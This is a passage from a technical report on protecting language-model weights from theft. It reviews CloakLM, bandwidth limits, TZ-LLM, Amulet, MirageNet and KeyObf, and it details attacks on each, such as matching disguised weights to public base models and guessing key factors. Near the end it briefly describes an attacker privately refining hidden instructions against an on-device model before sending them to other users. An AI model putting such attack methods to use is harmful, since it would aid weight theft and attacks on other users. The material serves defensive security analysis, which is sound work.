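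CloakLM also loads the layers in random order, so that someone watching PCIe cannot infer the model's structure from the sequence. It fills idle PCIe capacity with meaningless traffic, which in the group's test raised the time needed to copy 48 GB out of a GPU from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

The overhead is small. Shuffling the pages took about 1.5 to 3 seconds, depending on the setup, and the extra traffic added about 9 seconds to start-up for the eight-billion-weight model and 36 seconds for a 30-billion-weight one. After start-up, the researchers measured no slowdown in normal operation. An operator can reshuffle the pages while the model runs, and doing so every 1,500 steps left performance stable.

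Jain and colleagues assume that the host, its operating system, the hypervisor, the GPU drivers, the firmware and the serving software are trustworthy. They also assume the attacker reads memory or traffic from outside and never sees the translation table. Trusting the hypervisor is an odd fit for rented hardware, where the provider often runs it. The design protects against the provider's other customers and some of its technicians, but not against an administrator who can read the table.

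In the main test, the researchers copied GPU memory from outside and tried to rebuild the model. They gave the attacker the architecture and at least one correct answer to check against. Without CloakLM, they rebuilt 16 layers of a Llama model, 11 GB in all, in about eight hours. With CloakLM, they could not rebuild even 64 MB in that time.

CloakLM simulates the PCIe attack in software, recording the transfers and replaying them as an observer with snooping hardware would have seen them. Without the defence, the attack reconstructed a small image classifier perfectly. With shuffling, the copy's accuracy fell from about 0.9 to 0.5, which is no better than guessing between two classes. Nobody has shown the same result with real snooping hardware and a language model.

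### How hiding differs from encrypting

The number of ways to arrange $n$ pages is

$$n!=n\times(n-1)\times\dots\times1.$$

The 32 pages of a 64 MB model can be arranged in about $2.6\times10^{35}$ ways, roughly the number of possible 118-bit encryption keys. An attacker cannot feasibly try them all, which explains the test result.

But a shuffled page still contains a million correct weights, which offer clues about where the page belongs. Modern encryption would reveal no such clues without the key. GPUBreach found that simple statistics can identify a model's family even after fine-tuning. Weights from different layers may also differ enough to help sort the pages. A company that has adapted an open-weight model should assume that a thief can compare its pages with the public original. Jain's group tested an attack that tries different page orders, but did not test these methods. Even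 on unprotected memory, that attack handled only part of a model.

CloakLM's stated goal is "cost imposition, not secrecy", and the defence would count as successful if rebuilding the model cost more than training an equivalent one. Eight hours of failed attempts cannot establish that rebuilding would cost that much. The evidence supports the narrower claim that CloakLM defeats existing tools that depend on an orderly layout.

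If the table leaks, a thief with a memory copy from the same period can put the pages back in order at once. A 140 GB model fills about 70,000 pages, and 17 bits are enough to number each one, so the whole table takes up only about 150 kB. Reshuffling the pages makes an old table useless for later copies, but does not protect a copy already taken.

A leaked encryption key would be just as disastrous as a leaked CloakLM map. But confidential computing keeps the key away from the host's administrator, whereas the map is part of the ordinary software that CloakLM trusts.

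| Position of the thief | CloakLM | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator of the host or hypervisor | Can find the map | Blocked, unless the TEE or its attestation fails |
| Outside machine that reads GPU memory | Gets readable pages out of order | Blocked by the GPU's firewalls |
| Device on the PCIe connection | Sees readable weights in an unfamiliar order | Sees encrypted weights |
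| Malicious code in the approved serving software | Can read everything | Can read everything that software can |

Jain and colleagues present CloakLM as an addition to confidential computing, because it would scramble the plaintext that confidential computing leaves in GPU memory, but they did not test the two together. Adding CloakLM would help mainly if an attacker got past the GPU's firewalls or probed its memory directly. CloakLM is more useful on the many GPUs that have no confidential mode, where the alternative is often no protection.

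### How long a copy takes to leave

A remote thief who has reached readable weights still has to move them out of the building. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each takes up 140 GB. Sending $S$ bytes over a connection that carries $r$ bits a second takes

$$t=\frac{8S}{r}.$$

Copying the weights takes 1,120 seconds (about 19 minutes) at 1 Gbit/s and 112,000 seconds (about 31 hours) at 10 Mbit/s. If someone reaches the server four hours after the copying starts, a thief with the faster connection will already have all the weights, but one with the slower connection will have only 18 GB, about 13% of them, and will not be able to run the model.

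Such a limit suits language models because their answers are tiny compared with their weights. Bonn's server produced 25 tokens a second, so at about four bytes per token, one answer uses less than 1 kbit/s. Even if formatting made each token ten times larger, 10 Mbit/s would carry more than a thousand answers at once. A service that sends images or video could send far fewer responses at once within the same limit.

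Anthropic lists another layer of limits on outbound traffic among the safeguards it may add for servers that hold readable weights. The limit has to be enforced on a device the intruder doesn't control, and it has to apply to the whole site's combined traffic. If 100 servers each hold the model and each may send 10 Mbit/s, a thief who controls all of them can take a different hundredth of the weights from each and have the full set in 19 minutes.

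A bandwidth limit can't prevent theft, because it restricts how fast data leaves, not the total amount. LiteLLM's October attacker had 11 days between stealing the owner's token and publishing the malware, enough time to copy the 140 GB model eight times at 10 Mbit/s. The limit would have to be below about 1.2 Mbit/s for a single copy to take longer than 11 days. A thief could also reduce the copying time at 10 Mbit/s from 31 hours to less than eight by storing the weights in four bits instead of 16, with some loss of quality.

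A thief could stay far below the limit and hide the weights among ordinary answers. At 0.1 Mbit/s, the copy would take about 130 days, long enough for a security team to find the intruder if it looks for small, persistent flows as well as sudden peaks. A daily or monthly cap on each server's total traffic would help, because even a slow transfer adds up to 140 GB. These network controls would not stop someone from physically removing a disk.

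RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes sites with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND considers them feasible with proven technology but recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because these restrictions make them impractical for general use. A company that changes its serving software every week or rents GPUs wherever they are cheapest could not operate under them.

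## Amulet and TZ-LLM: models shipped to the customer's device

A model on a phone or laptop can work offline, the user's prompts never leave the device, and the developer saves the cost of servers. But the customer has the model file, the machine that runs it and as much time as they want to attack them. A developer that rents GPUs can choose a guarded data centre, but it can't keep customers away from hardware they own. Every customer also receives the same weights, so one successful thief can publish them for everybody.

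### Encrypted files and disguised code

Encrypting the model file stops someone who only copies the file, but anyone who controls the operating system can read the decrypted weights from memory while the app runs. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey in which most mobile apps left their models completely unprotected, without even encryption.

Other developers disguise the model. In *LLM for Mobile*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) described tools that scramble the information in a model file while keeping it usable, and others that turn the whole model into an executable program, so that a thief has to make sense of machine code instead of a separate model file. They concluded that such measures make reverse engineering much more laborious but cannot prevent it. They considered TEEs better for high-value systems, but hard to use across phones because most designs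 needed special software or hardware.

Later measurements support their view of disguised code. Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning*, used a tool that inspects running programs. It extracted 97.8% of the weights from models protected by ModelObfuscator, which renames operations and packs the weights into the program's code. It extracted 51.6% from models protected by DynaMO, which also keeps some values scaled by secret factors during the computation. The test models were small image classifiers, but a language model's program must also pass its numbers to the processor, so it should have the same weakness.

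The outlook for TEEs has improved more. TZ-LLM runs language models with up to eight billion weights inside a kind of TEE that many phones already have.

### TZ-LLM: the whole model in protected memory

Arm TrustZone divides a device into a normal world, which runs a full operating system and the user's apps, and a secure world, which runs its own very small operating system. Software in the normal world cannot read the secure world's memory, even with administrator rights. Programs in the secure world are usually small. They have little memory and no access to the neural processing unit (NPU), which speeds up AI.

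TZ-LLM stores the model encrypted on the device. It also stores the model's decryption key there, encrypted with a second key that the hardware protects. Only the secure operating system can decrypt the model's key, and it gives that key only to the program that runs the language model. Someone who copies the device's storage therefore cannot read the model.

Memory is a bigger problem. Llama 3 8B needs about 8 GB at one byte per weight, and phones have at most 24 GB, so permanently reserving 8 GB would be wasteful. A simple implementation that loaded the model only when needed delayed the first token by 11.6 seconds. TZ-LLM hides much of this delay by decrypting the weights for later layers while the processor works on earlier ones. It can do this because a language model uses its layers in a fixed order, which makes the next weights predictable.

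TZ-LLM keeps the secure world small by leaving most routine work to the normal operating system, which an attacker may control. Wang's group identify four points where a hostile operating system could return something harmful, and add a check at each.

| What the secure world needs | What a hostile system could do | Check |
|---|---|---|
| More memory | Offer an arbitrary address | The new block must directly follow the memory already in use |
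| Encrypted weights from storage | Return forged data | The checksum must match |
| A turn on the NPU | Start an unauthorised job, repeat an old one or change the order | The job must be ready, must not have run before and must have the next number in the sequence |
| Processor time for its threads | Run the threads in the wrong order | Locks inside the secure world make each thread wait for its turn |

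The NPU reads memory directly, so if the secure world gave it access to the weights while a job from an ordinary app was still running, that job could copy them out. To prevent this, TZ-LLM blocks the normal world from the NPU's controls, waits for any running job to finish, and only then gives the NPU access to the protected memory. This takes about 1,000 lines of code, compared with an estimated 60,000 or more for the full driver and its dependencies. The shorter code helps keep the trusted software small enough to check, although that software also includes llama.cpp, the much larger program that runs the model.

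The normal operating system can still measure how much memory each group of weights takes up and how long each NPU job lasts. These side channels may reveal the model's structure, but not the values of its weights. If the developer adapted a public model such as Llama, the structure is probably already public. Wang and colleagues know of no public report of anyone stealing an on-device language model's weights through a side channel. A developer who also wants to hide the structure could add dummy loading and dummy computation.

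Physical attacks are a more serious omission. TrustZone does not encrypt memory, so a skilled customer could open the device and read the weights from its memory chips. Wang's group exclude such attacks and expect future hardware to prevent them by encrypting memory, but the TEE.fail attack got around memory encryption on servers.

The group tested four language models with 1.1 to 8 billion weights on a development board. They compared TZ-LLM with an unprotected system that also loads its weights from storage for each request. On three benchmarks, TZ-LLM took on average 5% to 28% longer to produce the first token, depending on the model and the benchmark, and generated later tokens 1% to 5% more slowly. Compared with an unprotected model that stays in memory, TZ-LLM took 2.5 to 3.7 times as long to produce the first token on short chat prompts.

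These tests measured speed. The security case consists of arguments about each interface, with no reported attempts to break in. App developers can't install TZ-LLM on their own because it changes both operating systems, which normally requires the device manufacturer's involvement.

### Amulet: computing with disguised weights

*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) disguises the model's weights and leaves the disguised model in ordinary memory, where the customer can read it. It keeps only the secrets of the disguise in the protected area and lets an ordinary GPU do most of the computing.

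Take a layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad x=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix},\qquad Wx=\begin{pmatrix}4\\7\end{pmatrix}.$$

The protected area chooses two secret invertible matrices, $A$ for the input and $B$ for the output. It releases only the disguised weights $W'$:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'=BWA^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}5&0\\3&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

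When a request arrives, the protected area turns the input $x$ into $Ax=(3,2)$. The GPU does the main multiplication, applying $W'$ to this vector, and gets $(15,11)$ without ever holding $W$ or $x$. The protected area then multiplies the result by $B^{-1}$ to get the correct answer, $(4,7)$.

Amulet disguises each layer's weights to match the disguised output of the previous layer, so the numbers stay disguised throughout the model. Each inference needs only two exchanges with the protected area, one to disguise the input and one to restore the result, however many layers the model has. Because customers could learn about the disguise by choosing particular inputs, Amulet also mixes fresh random numbers into every input.

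Nonlinear steps are harder. ReLU, a common one, replaces each negative number with zero, which gives the wrong result on mixed numbers. Amulet therefore first converts the mixture into a shuffled table in which each true value appears several times, multiplied by random positive numbers. The GPU applies ReLU to the table and then restores the mixture. GELU, the equivalent step in GPT-2, doesn't work with multiplied values, so its table has to include the true values themselves among the others.

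On a laptop with Intel's SGX, an older kind of TEE, running a model with Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as running it unprotected on the GPU. The ratio was about 2.9 for GPT-2 and up to 4.8 for ResNet image classifiers. Running a model entirely inside the TEE took eight to nine times as long as using Amulet.

Most of the 12 test models were image classifiers or small language models, and the largest version of GPT-2 has only about 1.5 billion weights. Mao's group tested the language models on a standard task, classifying sentences as positive or negative, so the results don't show how well Amulet would work for generating text. To generate text, a model has to run once for each token, and every inference needs fresh random material, which took 0.72 seconds to prepare for GPT-2 Small. If each token counted as one inference, a 100-token answer would need 72 seconds of preparation. The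 device could prepare the material in advance, but a long conversation might exhaust its supply.

### Comparing a disguised model with its public base

Many private models are made by further training public ones, which usually changes the weights only a little. A thief can therefore download the public model and look for similarities between its weights and the disguised ones. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) explains how this defeats disguises that do little more than rescale and reorder the weights.

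The thief compares the directions of two lists of weights, $a$ and $b$, with the cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

It is 1 if both lists point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Multiplying either list by a positive number doesn't change it.

Suppose the public model contains the rows $(3,4)$ and $(4,-3)$, and training changed $(3,4)$ to $(3.1,4.2)$. The owner multiplies the new row by a secret factor of 5, which gives $(15.5,21)$, and moves it to another position. The disguised row's similarity to $(3,4)$ is still almost exactly 1, while its similarity to $(4,-3)$ is about $-0.01$, so the thief can tell that it came from $(3,4)$. Shrinking the disguised row to the length of $(3,4)$ gives about $(2.97,4.02)$, close to the private row. Real rows have thousands of numbers, which makes a false match even less likely.

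According to Mao and colleagues, *Game of Arrows*, a 2025 paper about protected language models, uses this similarity in direction to attack disguises. It also proposes a stronger disguise, ArrowCloak, which takes about 1.5 times as long as an earlier system, TSQP.

Disguising only the most important weights fails for a different reason. NNSplitter, which takes this approach, changes about 0.002% of a model's weights. The weights of a normally trained model form a smooth curve when sorted by size, so the changed ones stand out as clusters. Zheng's group point out that a thief can find these weights and retrain only them.

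Each row of Amulet's disguised matrix mixes all the rows and columns of the original, so comparing single rows should no longer work. Mao and colleagues make the stronger claim that the disguised model reveals nothing about the weights.

### What Amulet's proof assumes

Their proof uses mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If $O$ is everything the attacker observes, the claim is

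$$I(W;O)=0.$$

The main step of the proof shows that many different weights could have produced the same disguised matrix. In the example, the attacker can't rule out that the true weights were $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$, because the device would hold the same numbers if $A$ were also that matrix and $B$ were $W'$. Carlini's group faced a similar ambiguity when they recovered a last layer only up to an unknown matrix $G$.

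However, the existence of several possible explanations doesn't prove that the disguised matrix gives away zero information, because the matrix must also not make any of them more likely than it was before. Amulet draws the entries of its secret matrices from between $-1$ and 1. If all the true weights were 1,000 times larger, the disguised ones would be too, so a thief can infer something about the size of the originals. The proof also assumes that every possible $W$ is equally likely at the start, whereas a thief with the public base model already has a very good guess.

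The proof considers each layer separately, but the layers share secret matrices. Language models contain attention blocks, which relate the words of a text to one another, and the model adds each block's output to its input. Both must therefore have the same disguise, $N$. In the formulas Mao's group give, multiplying two of a block's disguised matrices cancels the secret between them and leaves $N^{-1}MN$, where $M$ is the product of the two true matrices. A disguise of this form never changes the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. The matrices from the example show the effect:

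$$AWA^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal still adds up to 5, as it does in $W$. The diagonal sums of the matrix's square, cube and higher powers are also unchanged, so an attention block in GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, can reveal up to 768 exact numbers about its weights. These are few compared with the 1.2 million weights in the two matrices, but a thief could use them to check which public model the owner started from, and might then be able to work out $N$ by comparing the two models. Mao and colleagues did not test this. They compared the overall statistics of the weights before and after the disguise, which would not show such a relationship.

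The shuffled tables also let the GPU count what share of a ReLU layer's inputs is positive, because multiplying by positive numbers doesn't change signs. A customer could gradually change one input and watch when that share changes to find where part of the network switches on. For GELU, the table contains the true values, mixed with many others in an unknown order.

The claim of zero information is therefore too strong. Amulet may still be hard to break, but like simpler disguises, it is secure only as long as nobody finds a practical attack. Its security also depends on the protected area, which the proof assumes leaks nothing. Mao's group cite a side-channel attack that steals weights from neural networks inside TEEs and recommend separate countermeasures.

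If TrustZone works, an attacker on a TZ-LLM device sees only encrypted weights, which are useless without the key. With Amulet, the attacker can save every disguised weight, and a method discovered later for removing the disguise would still work on those copies. For a model that fits into protected memory, TZ-LLM looks like the safer choice, and its measured slowdown was also smaller. Amulet is more useful on a device with a good GPU and a small TEE.

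### MirageNet: hiding image models among decoys

MirageNet presents ConvShatter, a method for disguising networks that recognise images. These networks use kernels, small grids of weights that slide across the picture. ConvShatter subtracts a secret mixture of random kernels from each real one, adds decoys and shuffles the order. The GPU computes with all the resulting kernels, and the protected area combines the results. If a true weight is 7 and the mixture contributes 2, the GPU holds 5 and the protected area later adds back the effect of the 2.

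To save computing time, ConvShatter subtracts the same mixture from every kernel in a layer. The difference between two disguised kernels therefore equals the difference between the real ones. For example, subtracting 2 turns weights of 7 and 9 into 5 and 7, which are still 2 apart. A thief would first have to separate out the decoys and undo the shuffling, but could use the public base model to tell which differences to look for. Zheng and colleagues do not report an attack that uses this comparison.

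The evaluation of ConvShatter compares a thief's copy with one trained only on the model's answers. Without protection, the stolen copy was 2.6 times as accurate as this baseline, and with ConvShatter it was only 0.56 times as accurate. The ratio below one probably means that the disguised weights misled that particular attack. It can't mean that ConvShatter makes copying harder than having no access to the weights, since a thief can always ignore the weights and train on the answers.

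The tests used AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet on small images. Zheng's group leaves attention blocks to future work, so the results provide little evidence about language models. The paper also appears unfinished. In the abstract, the figure of 16% less overhead than comparable schemes is followed by a note to replace it with the real value.

### Keys without trusted hardware

Song's group proposed KeyObf, which works without a TEE. It tries to make a copied model useless to anyone without a licence by tying the correct computation to a key.

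If the owner multiplies the weights of one layer by 0.2, a later step must multiply the result by 5 to compensate. KeyObf splits this 5 into two factors, 0.25 and 20, and stores only the 0.25 in the model. The missing 20 is called a key factor. Each customer receives a personal key and a licence file containing the encrypted key factors. If the key fits the licence, the program decrypts the factors and the model works normally. Otherwise the program does not run, and an attacker who removes the check still gets wrong answers because the factors are missing.

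Song and colleagues tested six image classifiers and no language models. Accuracy hardly changed for licensed users, but the average running time rose from 209 to 391 milliseconds. Almost all of the increase came from the disguises, and the key added only 0.3%. The inspection tool extracted 48.9% of the weights with or without the key.

The factors are easier to guess than an ordinary encryption key because they only have to be roughly right. In one arrangement, a ResNet model kept at least 90% of its accuracy when all the factors were up to about 3% too high or 5% too low. An attacker can try some values, measure how well the model works and improve the guess. This succeeded within 2,000 attempts in all three trials with ten factors but never with 88 or more, so the owner should use many factors. However, each arrangement had only three trials, and an attacker with unlimited time could make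 far more than 2,000 attempts.

All customers receive the same factors, encrypted with different keys, and without a TEE the program has to decrypt them in ordinary memory. A dishonest customer could read them there without having to guess, then publish them, which would unlock every copy of that model. Song's group assume that licensed users won't share their keys or licences, and they leave revocation to future work. KeyObf may deter casual copying between companies that have signed contracts, but it poorly suits an app with a million anonymous users.

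### Unlimited questions

Even if a device protected the model's weights perfectly, the customer could still query the model as often as the hardware allows. Mao and colleagues accept this and aim to keep an attacker from learning more than the questions and answers reveal. For classification, Amulet returns the chosen category without the scores, so attacks that depend on exact scores should fail, but an attacker can still train a copy of the model on the answers.

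A cloud provider can count requests, connect suspicious accounts and block them, but nobody monitors requests on the customer's own device. A device that generates ten tokens a second could produce about 630,000 answers of 500 tokens in a year, four times the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. A copy trained on those answers would be worth less than a copy of the best data-centre models, because a model that fits on a phone is weaker. But a competitor might still want the answers if the developer had trained the model for a valuable speciality.

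The same freedom lets an attacker test hidden instructions in private, as with the public model in Bonn, and then send the best one to other users. A guardrail in the normal world wouldn't stop these experiments, because the phone's owner can remove it. A guardrail inside the protected area would be harder to remove, but the attacker could still test it without leaving a record for the developer.

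The protected area could also limit the number of answers, if it kept the count where the customer couldn't reset it. With a limit of 200 a day, one phone would provide at most 73,000 answers a year, though a thief could get ten times as many by buying ten phones.
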